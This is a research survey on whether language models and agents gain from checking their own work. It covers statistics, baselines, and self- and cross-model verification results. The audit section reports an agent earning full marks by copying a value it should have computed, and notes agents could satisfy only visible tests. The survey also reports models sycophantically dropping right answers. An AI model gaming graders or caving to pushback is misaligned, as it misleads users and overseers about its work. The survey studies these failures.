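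Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, got a clear result by having every selection method choose from the same four stored answers to each of 2,918 mathematics and science problems. A separate, stronger model that checked the answers corrected 148 majority-vote errors and replaced 4 right answers with wrong ones. With the same prompt and the same answers, the models that had produced the answers lost between 2.2 and 3.3 points when they did the checking themselves. Luck in drawing the answers can't explain the difference, because the answers weren't redrawn for each method.

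The coin-toss model assumes that tasks change verdict independently. This assumption fails if a slow server or a broken website affects dozens of tasks in one run. The developer should therefore run one condition twice, without changing anything, and compare the two runs. If the plain agent's Monday run beats its Tuesday run by 45 tasks to 24, a lead of 40 to 27 for the agent with the new step is very weak evidence that the step helps.

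Repeated runs also let the developer average each task's results before comparing the versions. Counting five runs of 500 tasks as 2,500 separate tasks in McNemar's test would be a mistake, because runs of the same task resemble each other. Wang recommends keeping the results for each task because the spread of a few total scores is a poor estimate of the noise. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from total scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual results.

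Running each task more times reduces the random variation in its results, but chance still affects which tasks are in the benchmark. Error bars based only on reruns therefore apply only to those tasks, and Wang criticises evaluations that use them to support broader claims. To generalise to other tasks, the developer also has to account for how much the effect varies from task to task.

The number of runs needed depends mostly on the size of the gain. For SWE-bench Verified with typical noise, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gain requires two runs per version, while a 2-point gain requires nine and a 1-point gain requires 36. Smaller benchmarks need more runs. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* specifies three attempts at each of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.1. If results on those tasks vary as much between runs as results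 on SWE-bench Verified, two agents would have to differ by almost seven points for the difference to be statistically significant.

A developer who tries 20 wordings of "check your work" should also expect one to look significant by luck, and can guard against this with a stricter threshold or a fresh test of the winner. A non-significant result, however, doesn't show that there is no effect. With 150 questions, Mirzaei could reliably detect only differences of about five or six points, and so could easily have missed a useful gain of three points.

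### Spending the same tokens another way

Even a real gain may come from the extra tokens rather than from checking. If the new step doubles token use, the developer could have used those tokens for a second independent attempt. A fair baseline therefore uses the same number of tokens in the simplest way available, which for questions with short answers is a majority vote over independent attempts.

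Mirzaei built this baseline for three small models and two sets of mathematics problems. The models answered each question 16 times. Mirzaei repeatedly drew smaller groups from these answers, took the majority answer in each group, and plotted the accuracy of voting against the number of tokens used. Each method was then compared with voting at the same number of tokens. On harder problems, for example, the 7-billion-parameter model got 66.7% right with Self-Refine, using 2,627 tokens per question, and 73.0% with voting. In 36 such comparisons, no method was reliably better than voting. In ten, the method was reliably worse, and all ten involved the model judging or rewriting its own work.

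Mirzaei compared two ways of choosing an answer that use almost the same compute. Each model generated eight answers and picked the best, and Mirzaei then took a vote among the same eight, choosing the most common answer. Voting scored 5 to 17 points higher for the two smaller models, but only 1 to 2 points higher for the largest, too little to rule out chance. Judging their own answers seems to hurt models less as they improve, so these results shouldn't be applied to current frontier models, especially agents with tools.

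The baseline is harder to build for agents. Where voting doesn't work, as with scripts, the developer needs another way to choose among attempts without using hidden information, such as running tests that the agent wrote. Pass@k is too generous a baseline because it assumes that a correct attempt is always chosen if there is one. Repeating whole attempts also uses many more tokens. In Simhadri's experiment, a vote among three runs on HotPotQA raised accuracy from 38.3% to 44.4% but tripled the number of tokens. The count should include the tokens an agent reads as well as those it writes. Mirzaei counted only written tokens, which favours methods in which the agent rereads its own drafts.

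Checking can improve results even when compared with a token-matched baseline. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) used language models to check automatically generated web tasks. A coordinated set of checks raised the share of feasible tasks from 70.4% with a single checker to 87.4%, using nearly the same number of tokens.

### Giving every method the same information

In some experiments, the agent gets oracle feedback and tries again after each failure. An agent that succeeds on 30% of attempts and learns nothing from its failures will still solve 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, of its tasks if it gets up to three attempts and stops at the first success. A reflection method that also reaches 66% with the same feedback and number of attempts has added nothing, even though it scores 36 points higher than a single attempt. It should be compared with an agent that gets the same feedback and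 number of attempts but starts again after each failure without reflecting.

Published comparisons often lack a rival method that receives the same grading signal. Simhadri stopped Reflexion as soon as its answer matched the reference, with a maximum of seven trials, while the voting methods received no such signal. Simhadri points out that this makes Reflexion's accuracy and cost look better than they would be in real use. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* also compares correction methods that receive the signal with a vote that does not. On GPQA, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters started at 21% and reached 67% with one correction method, 61% with a second, and 31% with a vote among ten answers. The 6-point gap between the two correction methods is better evidence for the first method than its 36-point lead over the vote, because the vote lacked the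 signal.

On multiple-choice questions, telling a model that its answer is wrong also gives away part of the solution. With four options, a model that guesses among the remaining three will be right a third of the time, so *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) uses 33.3% as its baseline. When told only that their answers were wrong, DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3% of them and Claude corrected 37.2%. GPT-4o did no better than chance at 33.4%, and the Mistral and Llama models corrected only about 17%.

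### Checking that a pass is a real pass

A higher pass count matters only if the passes reflect real work. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) audit recorded benchmark passes in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*. They rerun the benchmark's grader on the saved output to see whether it still passes. They trace the answer's values through the trajectory to see whether the agent computed them, read them from a legitimate source or just typed them in. They compare the agent's final claim of success with the regraded result. Finally, they run the task five more times to see whether the result stays in the same band (pass, partial or fail).

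An agent can get full marks on a task without doing all the required work or being able to pass consistently. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol got full marks for annotating a clinical gene variant. Regrading confirmed the score, and its claim held up. But it had copied a value from the prompt that the task required it to compute, and it passed only three of five repeats. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also got full marks on its task, which was to price an option. The audit traced all 60 of its values to computations or input files, and it passed all five repeats.

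Across five agents, only 19 of 84 recorded passes on this benchmark cleared all four checks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, 76 of 180 did, and the most common problem was instability.

The other passes were not necessarily fake. Ten of the 84 failed automatically because the auditors could not rerun the grader offline. An agent that passes four repeats out of five also fails the stability check, although it can clearly do the task. The stability measurement is also noisy. Sonnet's results changed band on 25% of 87 tasks in one round of repeats and on 46% of 50 of those tasks in another. The rule can also be too lenient, since it requires only that the repeats agree. One of the 19 trusted passes scored zero in all five repeats.

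The tracing can also miss reference values that executed code writes. When Sediqin and colleagues planted reference values in clean runs, their method caught 36 of the 38 that had no source, but only 2 of the 45 that executed code had written. Still, every verdict of unearned work that was checked by hand was upheld, including all 49 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

In a test of self-checking, the audit should cover runs with and without the new step, with particular attention to tasks that the agent appears to pass only because of it. An agent under pressure to make a final check succeed could copy an expected value or write code that satisfies only the visible tests. If many of the 40 gains in the earlier example came about this way, the step would have helped the agent pass the grader without improving its work.

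## Experiments where a model re-checks an answer with no new evidence

The simplest self-checking experiment gives the model no tools or new evidence. The model answers a question, gets its answer back with an instruction to review it, and may then change it. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction. Early experiments mostly found that reviewing made answers worse. Later ones found clear gains on certain tasks, and some explain why strong models gain so little.

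### The early experiments

Huang and colleagues give an example in which re-checking fixed a wrong answer. Christina invites 16 friends to a party and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them won't come. Each bag costs $2. GPT-3.5 accounted for the absences twice, by subtracting the absent guests and then multiplying by 0.75, and answered $18. When told to look for problems, it corrected the mistake and answered $24.

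Such repairs were less common than new mistakes. The first review lowered GPT-4's score from 191 to 183 out of 200, so it changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones. A second review lowered the score to 178, so between 13 and 22 of the originally right answers were now wrong. When GPT-4 had oracle feedback on which answers to leave alone, its score rose to 195 instead.

The losses were larger on multiple-choice questions about common sense, where one review cut GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 38.1%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options were plausible and that asking the model to find problems pushed it towards one of them. The wording of the request also mattered. On 200 mathematics problems, GPT-4-Turbo lost seven right answers when asked to "report any serious problems" and one when asked to verify its answer and explain.

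In *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023), ten models answered questions from seven classification tasks, and a simulated user then challenged every answer, right or wrong. When the user asked "Are you sure?", the models changed 27% of their answers and accuracy fell by 8.1 points on average. When the user said "I don't think so, are you sure?", they changed 57% and accuracy fell by 22.9 points.

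The models could partly distinguish their wrong answers from their right ones. Averaged over all the challenges, GPT-4 changed 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. But about 88% of its initial answers were right, so it lost more right answers than it gained, and accuracy fell by 6.4 points. The experiment is also a poor test of careful checking, since the typical reply to a challenge was only 36 words long. It mostly measured sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with the user. Fine-tuning one small model on artificial conversations of this kind reduced its accuracy loss by 60%.

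Some early gains from self-checking came from feedback prompts that stated the task more clearly than the first prompt. In one Self-Refine task, the model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but only the feedback prompt made clear that it had to use all of them. Self-Refine reported that self-checking raised the share of concepts covered from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, the model covered 81.8% on its first attempt, and self-checking lowered that to 75.1%.

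### When the checker rejects right answers

A strong model has little room to improve on school mathematics. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested GPT-4 on puzzles that it usually failed and that a program could check. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, no two connected points may share a colour. In Blocksworld, the player plans a sequence of moves to rearrange blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with the familiar names disguised.

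Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 propose a solution, judge it in a separate call and try again if it found a fault, for up to 15 rounds. The prompt included all its earlier attempts and criticisms. They then replaced the judge with a program that was always right. In one version, GPT-4 was told only that its last attempt was wrong. In another, it got the original question again each time, with no record of its failed attempts.

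| Puzzle (100 of each) | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Program checks, GPT-4 sees earlier attempts | Program checks, GPT-4 starts afresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% |

Performance in graph colouring collapsed because GPT-4 could not recognise valid colourings. It accepted only 5 of 118 valid colourings (4%) but 25 of 382 invalid ones (7%), so it was slightly more likely to accept a colouring that was wrong. It kept discarding valid colourings, so its final answer was whatever it had produced last. Checking a colouring only requires looking at each connection in turn, but GPT-4's criticisms cited connections that did not exist. In Blocksworld, the one puzzle where self-checking helped, it accepted 85% of valid plans and 19% of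 invalid ones.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit came from having many attempts and a reliable judge, and that the content of the criticism hardly mattered. Their results support this for three of the four puzzles. In Blocksworld, however, success rose to 87% when the program also pointed out the first error in each plan, compared with 68% from fresh attempts. So on some tasks a model can use good criticism even if it can't produce it.

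### Finding an error and fixing it

To test finding mistakes separately from correcting them, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions written by Google's PaLM 2 and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. The tasks were simple, such as sorting words or tracking objects as people swap them. In one solution, PaLM 2 was sorting four words and dropped "hypochlorite" at the fourth step, although it put the word back in the final answer. Human annotators agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were. GPT-4, the best model tested, located the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 52.9% of solutions.

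PaLM 2 was then told where each mistake was. The scaffold deleted the faulty step and everything after it, and PaLM 2 wrote a different step and continued from there. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task. Restarting from a random step corrected only 5% to 22%, so knowing the location helped more than just getting another try.

Even with perfect error locations, the effect of restarting depends on the initial success rate. In the object-tracking task, restarting corrected 44% of wrong answers and made 7% of right answers wrong. Tyen and colleagues calculate that this would raise a success rate of 50% to 68.6% but lower one of 99% to 92.8%. The 7% comes from only three of 45 answers, so the 92.8% figure is very uncertain.

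This result seems to conflict with Li's finding that three models did worse when told where their error was. A likely explanation is that PaLM 2 never saw the faulty step again, whereas a model that is only told about a mistake still has the bad reasoning in its context. Once the step is deleted, the model just has to solve the rest of the problem from a correct start. The true location also shows whether there is a mistake at all, which is much of the information a model lacks when it reviews its own work.

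*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* tackled the missing half of the problem by changing how models write their solutions. It had eight models produce one step at a time, each containing a single observation, calculation or deduction. The model then named the first faulty step by number, and the scaffold restarted from the step before it. On answers known to be wrong, the models restarted from an error-free beginning 36–90% of the time, against 17–67% when they had to find the error in ordinary running text. Restarts from an error-free beginning were 2.7 times as likely to reach the right answer. (Three Claude models decided where the first error was, so these figures rest on their judgement.)

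When the models also had to decide which answers were wrong, the method corrected 10.8% of wrong answers and made 3.9% of right answers wrong. By the break-even condition, those rates would raise accuracy for a model that starts below about 73% and lower it for one that starts above. Locating errors more accurately therefore made repair easier, but the main obstacle was still deciding whether an answer needed repair.

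### Why strong models gain least from checking themselves

If models judge their own answers poorly, another model may judge them better. Lu and colleagues tested this with 37 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks. Three were artificial: Sudoku, matrix multiplication and 3SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver sets variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. The others covered school and competition mathematics, common sense, graduate-level science, and general knowledge of the sciences and social sciences.

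The main comparison used 21 post-trained models from the Llama3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. Each model judged its own answers, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families. Lu and colleagues calculated the verifier gain for each pairing.

Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers, larger when they checked answers from another model in the same family, and largest when they checked answers from a different family. Models that were better at solving problems did not gain more from checking their own answers. They were also more likely to accept a wrong answer if it came from themselves or a model in the same family, and slightly less likely if it came from another family. For Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the strongest families, the gain from self-checking was close to zero. The older Qwen2.5 and Llama3 families still gained something. This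 fits Song and colleagues' earlier finding that larger models benefited more, since that study also used older families.

One explanation is that the stronger models had already checked their work. The counts of phrases such as "let me check" showed that Qwen3 and DeepSeek usually do this unprompted, while the two older families rarely do. Before it answers, a model that checks as it works will have corrected many of the mistakes it can recognise. Most of the remaining mistakes are ones its first check missed, and a second check by the same model will probably miss them too.

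Another explanation is that models favour reasoning like their own. Lu and colleagues found that the more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one model accepted the other's wrong answers. They also found that after reinforcement learning made the Qwen models better at solving problems, the models consistently gained less from checking themselves but became more useful as checkers for models from other families.

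Part of the difference may arise because less accurate models leave more errors to correct. A model that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points from checking itself, but it can add up to 60 when it checks a model that is right 40% of the time. The cross-family averages include many such pairs. This can't easily explain why similar models missed more of each other's errors, though, so a developer who can use a second model has some reason to choose one from another family.

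The gains also varied by task, and were largest on Sudoku, 3SAT and both sets of mathematics problems. They were smaller on questions about science or common sense, much as they were on the trivia questions in Song and colleagues' experiment, because checking such an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

### Rechecking that models do unprompted

Models that check as they work may check too much. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to label the steps in mathematical reasoning by four open models. Often about a third of the steps were reflections on the reasoning so far. Many of these reflections rechecked earlier results, and 85–95% of the rechecks only confirmed them. The models also reflected more on the easier problems. *First Try Matters* (2025) found the same pattern by comparing the first answer in a model's reasoning with its final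 one.

A high rate of confirmation doesn't prove that the checks are bad. If 95% of a model's intermediate results are right, even a perfect check will confirm 95% of them. Long and colleagues tested whether the checks were worth the extra reasoning. Whenever a model began a recheck, the scaffold inserted a statement that the result needed no further checking. This shortened the reasoning by 11–13% and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points in the three models tested, so the few rechecks that found errors had improved accuracy.

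They then tried to interrupt only the useless rechecks. They collected about 10,000 earlier rechecks, which GPT-5 had labelled as useful or not. When a model began a new recheck, the scaffold looked up the 30 most similar cases and interrupted it only if more than 80% of them had been useless. Reasoning became 8–9% shorter on average. Accuracy rose by about half a point for two models and fell by 0.9 points for the third, differences small enough to be chance. Stopping a model as soon as it first states an answer shortens reasoning more but also loses more accuracy. For Qwen3-8B, it cut reasoning by 30% and accuracy by 3.8 points.

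So the unprompted checks in these models had some value, but the models distributed them poorly. How often a recheck is useful also depends on the problems. About 30% of the rechecks in the collection of earlier cases, which came from a different set of problems, were useful, several times the rate on some of the benchmarks.

### Answers that are easier to check than to find

The pessimistic results come largely from older models and from tasks that offer no easy way to check an answer. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) chose tasks where a review was more likely to help. One was SAT, the general form of the logic puzzle that Lu and colleagues used. A large SAT problem can be very hard to solve, but the model can check a solution just by going through the conditions one by one. They also tested multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last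 Exam.

They counted how many answers went from wrong to right and from right to wrong, which makes it possible to work out the correction and corruption rates:

| Model | SAT: before and after | Corrected | Corrupted | Humanity's Last Exam: before and after | Corrected | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 35% → 65% | 50% | 6% | 10% → 13% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% → 94% | 74% | 0% | 11% → 14% | 12% | 77% |
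| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79% → 93% | 68% | 0.5% | 14% → 20% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 61% → 83% | 58% | 0.7% | 17% → 24% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro (version 3 for SAT, 2.5 for the exam) | 97% → 100% | 100% | 0% | 34% → 35% | 16% | 27% |

Every score rose, but for different reasons. On SAT, the models corrected at least half of their errors and left nearly all their right answers alone. Claude Haiku, for example, got 76% of the answers right at first and kept all of them. Extra attempts alone are unlikely to produce that pattern, because a model that solved the puzzle again would sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one.

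On the exam questions, four of the five models changed more than half of their right answers to wrong ones. Their scores still rose because they had few right answers to lose. At the rates at which DeepSeek corrected wrong answers and spoiled right ones, review breaks even when initial accuracy is about 22%, so with the same rates it would lower the score of a model that started at 30%. The models seem to have answered the questions again more than they checked their first answers. Stav and colleagues did not compare the review with a vote among several attempts, so some of the gain may have come from using more tokens.

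A similar divide appeared within BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. Review tended to help more on tasks whose answers two judge models rated as easier to check (a correlation of 0.65). When no answer is clearly right, a model reviewing its work can make needless changes. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

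### Training models to check their answers

Models may also check their answers poorly because of how they were trained. Standard reinforcement learning rewards a model for giving a right answer, but not for recognising a wrong one. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the two rewards by training two versions of each of three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. One version learned to solve mathematics problems, and the other learned only to judge whether its own solutions were right. The rewards in training were based on an answer key, but the finished model checks without one.

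Training the smaller models to solve problems did little to improve their checking. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model judged another model's solutions, its accuracy was 45.6% before training, 46.0% after learning to solve and 62.3% after learning to check. The 3-billion-parameter model got worse at checking after learning to solve. For the largest model, the two kinds of training led to similar checking accuracy, 68.8% and 69.5%, so solving and checking may not be separate skills in larger models.

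Training models only to check answers also taught them to solve problems. Across six mathematics benchmarks, models trained only as checkers did about as well as those trained to solve. The smallest model scored 21.7% after learning to check and 20.2% after learning to solve, while the largest scored 38.4% and 38.9%. The checkers also wrote much less. The largest model used 1,152 tokens per problem after learning to check and 4,458 after learning to solve.

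Chen and colleagues tested whether the models had become better at noticing mistakes by having GPT-4.1 insert errors into partly finished solutions and asking the models to continue. The version trained to check reached the right answer more often than either the original model or the one trained to solve. At all three model sizes, alternating between the two kinds of training gave better average scores than training only to solve, with the largest model reaching 40.3%.

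This is good evidence that a weak checker can improve without a new source of information. It is less clear how much frontier models would gain. Lu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 was one of the model families that hardly ever checked their work unprompted, so it had more to learn than a model that already does. Other researchers have trained models to correct their answers. *AhaPro* (2026) still describes unaided self-correction as unreliable, but it also cites SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to improve its answer over several turns.

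### From answers to actions

In all these experiments, the question contains all the information the model gets. A SAT puzzle lists every condition a solution must meet, so a careful reader can be certain that a solution is right. An agent's task rarely lists every condition. If the agent's work breaks a rule, that rule may be in a file it hasn't opened, and rereading the work won't reveal the mistake. The large gains on SAT therefore may not carry over to agents, even when their work seems just as easy to check.

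The losses in these experiments may not carry over to agents either. A model re-checking a correct answer here can only reason further, and it may switch to a wrong one. An agent can also run the program or open the source, which may confirm the answer before the agent changes it.

Mistakes are also harder for an agent to correct. Tyen and colleagues could delete a faulty step and continue without it, but an agent that has overwritten a file or sent an email can't undo the action by deleting it from its record. Checking is most useful before such actions, and experiments in which a model reviews only a finished answer don't measure that benefit.

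Finally, an agent's mistakes can spread. If it misreads a setting at step 3 of 30, much of its later work may depend on the error. Catching the error immediately could save the whole run, while a review at the end might find it with too little budget left to fix it. Lu and colleagues studied single answers and left multi-turn work to future research, so their results can't show when an agent should check.

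## Experiments that add or remove checking in agents with tools

A check that gives an agent new facts should help more than rereading its own work, but results vary widely with the kind of check. In one large experiment on bug fixing, telling agents to do more testing or less barely changed how many tasks they solved.

### Telling agents to write more tests or fewer

Agents that fix bugs often write small test files as they work. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) report that Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and solved 63.4% of the benchmark, while GPT-5.2 wrote them for 2.4% and solved 71.8%. A comparison between different models can't show what the tests contributed, so they also changed the prompt. They told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one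 new test file per task, and told Kimi and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner to write none. They paired each of these 2,000 runs with the same model's published run on the same task, where the prompt only recommended testing edge cases.

| Model | New instruction | Solved before (of 500) | Solved after | Newly solved | No longer solved | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | 27 | 27 | +9.0% |
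| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | 17 | 22 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | No new tests | 317 | 304 | 43 | 56 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | No new tests | 300 | 291 | 48 | 57 | −32.9% |

None of the differences in solved tasks was statistically significant, but token use changed substantially for every model except Gemini. GPT-5.2 wrote 20% more tokens and solved no more tasks. Without its test files, Kimi read half as many tokens and solved 13 fewer tasks. Even if that drop was a real effect, the test files used about 12.6 million extra input tokens for each additional task solved, compared with an average of about 1.1 million per solved task.

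This doesn't show that running code is useless, because the prompts were about new test files. The agents could still run the project's existing tests or try out a line of code at the command line. The contents of the test files suggest that this was often a good substitute. They had several times as many statements that print a value as statements that check one, and an agent can print a value without writing a test file. In the tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 solved with test files, for example, it wrote about 20 print statements and 5 checks per task.

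Kimi and DeepSeek followed the instructions only in part. Kimi still wrote test files for 148 of the 488 tasks where it had written them before, and DeepSeek for 69 of 442. Gemini followed the prompt almost completely, but it had already written tests for 310 tasks, so the prompt could make a difference on only 190.

The results are also compatible with a modest benefit from test files. For Kimi, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, and Chen and colleagues say their comparison does not establish equal effectiveness. In the 373 tasks where DeepSeek stopped writing test files, it lost 49 solved tasks and gained 28, a difference that would be significant under McNemar's test. However, whether an agent writes a test file depends partly on how the run is going, so those tasks aren't a fair sample. In the corresponding tasks for Kimi, it lost 42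 and gained 31, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Self-checks and separate reviewers

A developer can also decide when the agent's work is checked and which model does it. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 checking designs on seven coding models, using 31 tasks from Terminal-Bench and about 30 from SWE-bench Verified, with three runs per task. In some designs, the agent received an instruction at the start to verify its work, or reminders after it edited files. In others, the scaffold kept the agent working when it tried to finish, either by prompting it to check or by rejecting the result outright. In the rest, a separate model reviewed the work.

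| Kind of check | Terminal-Bench (from 55.1%) | SWE-bench Verified (from 70.9%) | Cost relative to no added check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 points | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93–1.08× |
| Reminders during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85–1.12× |
| Reopening the finished work | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.48–1.76× for rejections |
| Review by a separate model | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00–1.25× |

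The reviewer was Qwen3.7-Plus, which is cheaper than most of the models it reviewed. It started with a fresh context, read the task and the agent's changes, and ran its own tests in the agent's workspace, but it was not allowed to change the work. The agent then received the findings and could make repairs.

In one task, MiniMax-M2.5 wrote a pattern to find dates in log lines, tested it, and declared the task complete. The reviewer then tried a line with the date before the IP address. The pattern missed the date, and the agent fixed it. In another task, Qwen3.7-Max translated a COBOL program into Python and checked it on valid and invalid transactions. The reviewer tried a subtraction with a result below zero. The Python program wrote a minus sign, which the COBOL program's unsigned field would have left out, so the record had the wrong format. In both cases the agent had already run tests,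 and the reviewer found the error with a test the agent hadn't run.

The experiment doesn't show why the reviewer found better tests. Possible reasons are that it was usually from a different model family than the agent, that its only job was to look for faults, and that in some designs it had not seen the agent's reasoning. Showing it the full trajectory as well had no consistent effect on success and raised the reviewer's cost by 29–43%.

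The size of the gains is also uncertain. One design that told agents to run and check their finished work raised Qwen3.7-Max's score on Terminal-Bench by 10.7 points and lowered DeepSeek V4-Flash's by the same amount. With so few tasks, much of that could be chance. Averaging over seven models helps, but nearly all the designs share the same baseline runs, so a baseline that scored low by chance would inflate nearly every gain in the table. Comparing the designs with each other avoids this problem. The best review design beat the best self-check by 3.5 points on Terminal-Bench but only 0.4 on SWE-bench Verified. Cost is a stronger argument for the reviewer, which cost much less than rejecting finished work. A rejection typically led the main agent to take another 12 to 19 steps on Terminal-Bench.

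Additional reviews raised the success rate a little further. On Terminal-Bench, it was 62.7% with one review, 65.6% with two rounds and 66.1% with four. When four reviewers worked independently and the agent received their findings together, the success rate was 65.8%, and the total cost was a third higher than with a single reviewer.

Zhang and colleagues also had agents build 18 visual and interactive products, such as a playable game, and asked people to compare the results without telling them which design had produced each one. The review designs won 13 to 24 percentage points more often than they lost. The designs that used an initial instruction or reminders each lost about 3 points more often than they won.

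### Checking the answers of search agents

Checking is promising for search questions because many take far more work to answer than to verify. One question in BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, asks for a 1992 video game from a series whose first game appeared in a famous record book, whose third inspired a later sequel, and whose fifth was the first with a Chinese dub. Finding the game may mean looking through dozens of series, but checking a suggested title takes only a few searches.

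Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, found that GLM-4.5 made an average of 75 tool calls to find an answer and 18 to check one on 100 BrowseComp questions. The checker was the same model with the same search tools and a new prompt, which told it to look for evidence on each condition in the question and give a confidence score.

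A majority vote among eight of GLM-4.5's attempts was right 35.7% of the time. Increasing the number of attempts to 32 raised accuracy to 40.8% and took about 560 more tool calls per question. Checking the original eight answers and weighting the votes by the checker's confidence raised it to 45% with about 100 more calls. With K2, a model from Moonshot AI, 24 extra attempts took 370 calls and raised accuracy from about 10% to 15.2%, while checking took 77 calls and raised it to 18%. On 100 questions, a difference of a few points in accuracy could be luck, but the difference in tool calls is too large for that.

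Voting works poorly here because a right answer may turn up only once among many wrong ones. On 67% of the questions, at least one of GLM-4.5's 32 attempts was right. The advantage of checking shrinks on easier questions. On GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, K2 needed almost as many tool calls to check an answer (5.8) as to produce one (6.2).

An answer can get a high overall confidence score and still fail one of the question's conditions. In *FineVerify*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the model split each question into conditions, about 13 for one benchmark and three or four for the others. The model then searched for evidence on each condition and marked the condition as supported, contradicted or not found. An answer's score was the share of its conditions that the evidence supported. The system stopped as soon as an answer met every condition, and otherwise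 returned the best of four answers.

They tested this on 564 questions from four search benchmarks. The results for GPT-5-mini were:

| Method | Right answers | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 59.2% | $0.11 |
| Four attempts, majority vote | 60.1% | $0.41 |
| Four attempts, one overall check score each | 64.7% | $0.59 |
| Four attempts, most confident answer | 65.8% | $0.41 |
| Four attempts, new answer written from all four | 66.3% | $0.48 |
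| Up to four attempts, each condition checked | 67.4% | $0.45 |

The gain over a single attempt is 8.2 points at four times the cost. But the separate checks added only 1.6 points, for about four cents, over making four attempts and taking the answer the model was most confident in. For Gemini-3-flash, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 76.9%, but having the model write a new answer from all four attempts did about as well, at 76.8%.

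The checks mattered more when there were more answers to choose from. On BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 49.5% with one attempt to 70.0% when the checks chose among 16, while majority voting hardly improved. With 12 attempts and the checks, GPT-5-mini beat the larger GPT-5. This is better evidence for checking each condition than the average gain with four attempts, because the other ways of choosing levelled off or improved only slowly as attempts were added.

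The gain from checking depends heavily on how the system treats missing evidence. When Zhao and colleagues counted "not found" as if the evidence supported the condition, GPT-5-mini's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus fell from 60.5% to 50.5%, which removed nearly all the gain. Wrong answers in these benchmarks are often nearly right. In a small sample, GPT-5-mini found support for 43% of the conditions when the answer was wrong, and Gemini for 81%. The sign of a wrong answer is usually a condition with no supporting evidence, and much less often a direct contradiction.

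### Sending an answer back with evidence

*Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (2026) used checks to guide new attempts. Wan, Fang and colleagues compared research agents' failed runs with solutions written by people and sorted 555 errors into 13 types, such as relying on a poor source or drawing a conclusion too early. Their system, DeepVerifier, uses this list as a rubric. It summarises a run, looks for behaviour that matches a known type of error, and writes up to three questions whose answers would settle the doubtful points. A second agent researches those questions, and a judge scores the original answer from 1 to 4. If the score is 1 or 2, the original agent tries again with the feedback.

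One experiment compared three versions of a checker on answers to GAIA questions that require web browsing. The published percentages imply that 48 of the 90 answers were right and 42 were wrong.

| Checker | Wrong answers rejected (of 42) | Right answers rejected (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Judges the run without further research | 6 | 0 |
| Researches, but without targeted questions | 20 | 3 |
| Researches targeted questions | 30 | 10 |

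Without new evidence, the checker caught obvious breakdowns but accepted answers that rested on a bad source or an invented fact. With tools but no targeted questions, it tended to redo the whole task and repeat the agent's mistakes. The full system caught the most errors, but it also rejected a fifth of the correct answers. Those rejections matter little for an agent that is wrong half the time. For an agent that started at 95% accuracy, the same check would lower accuracy unless a retry's chance of fixing a rejected wrong answer was more than five times its chance of spoiling a rejected correct one.

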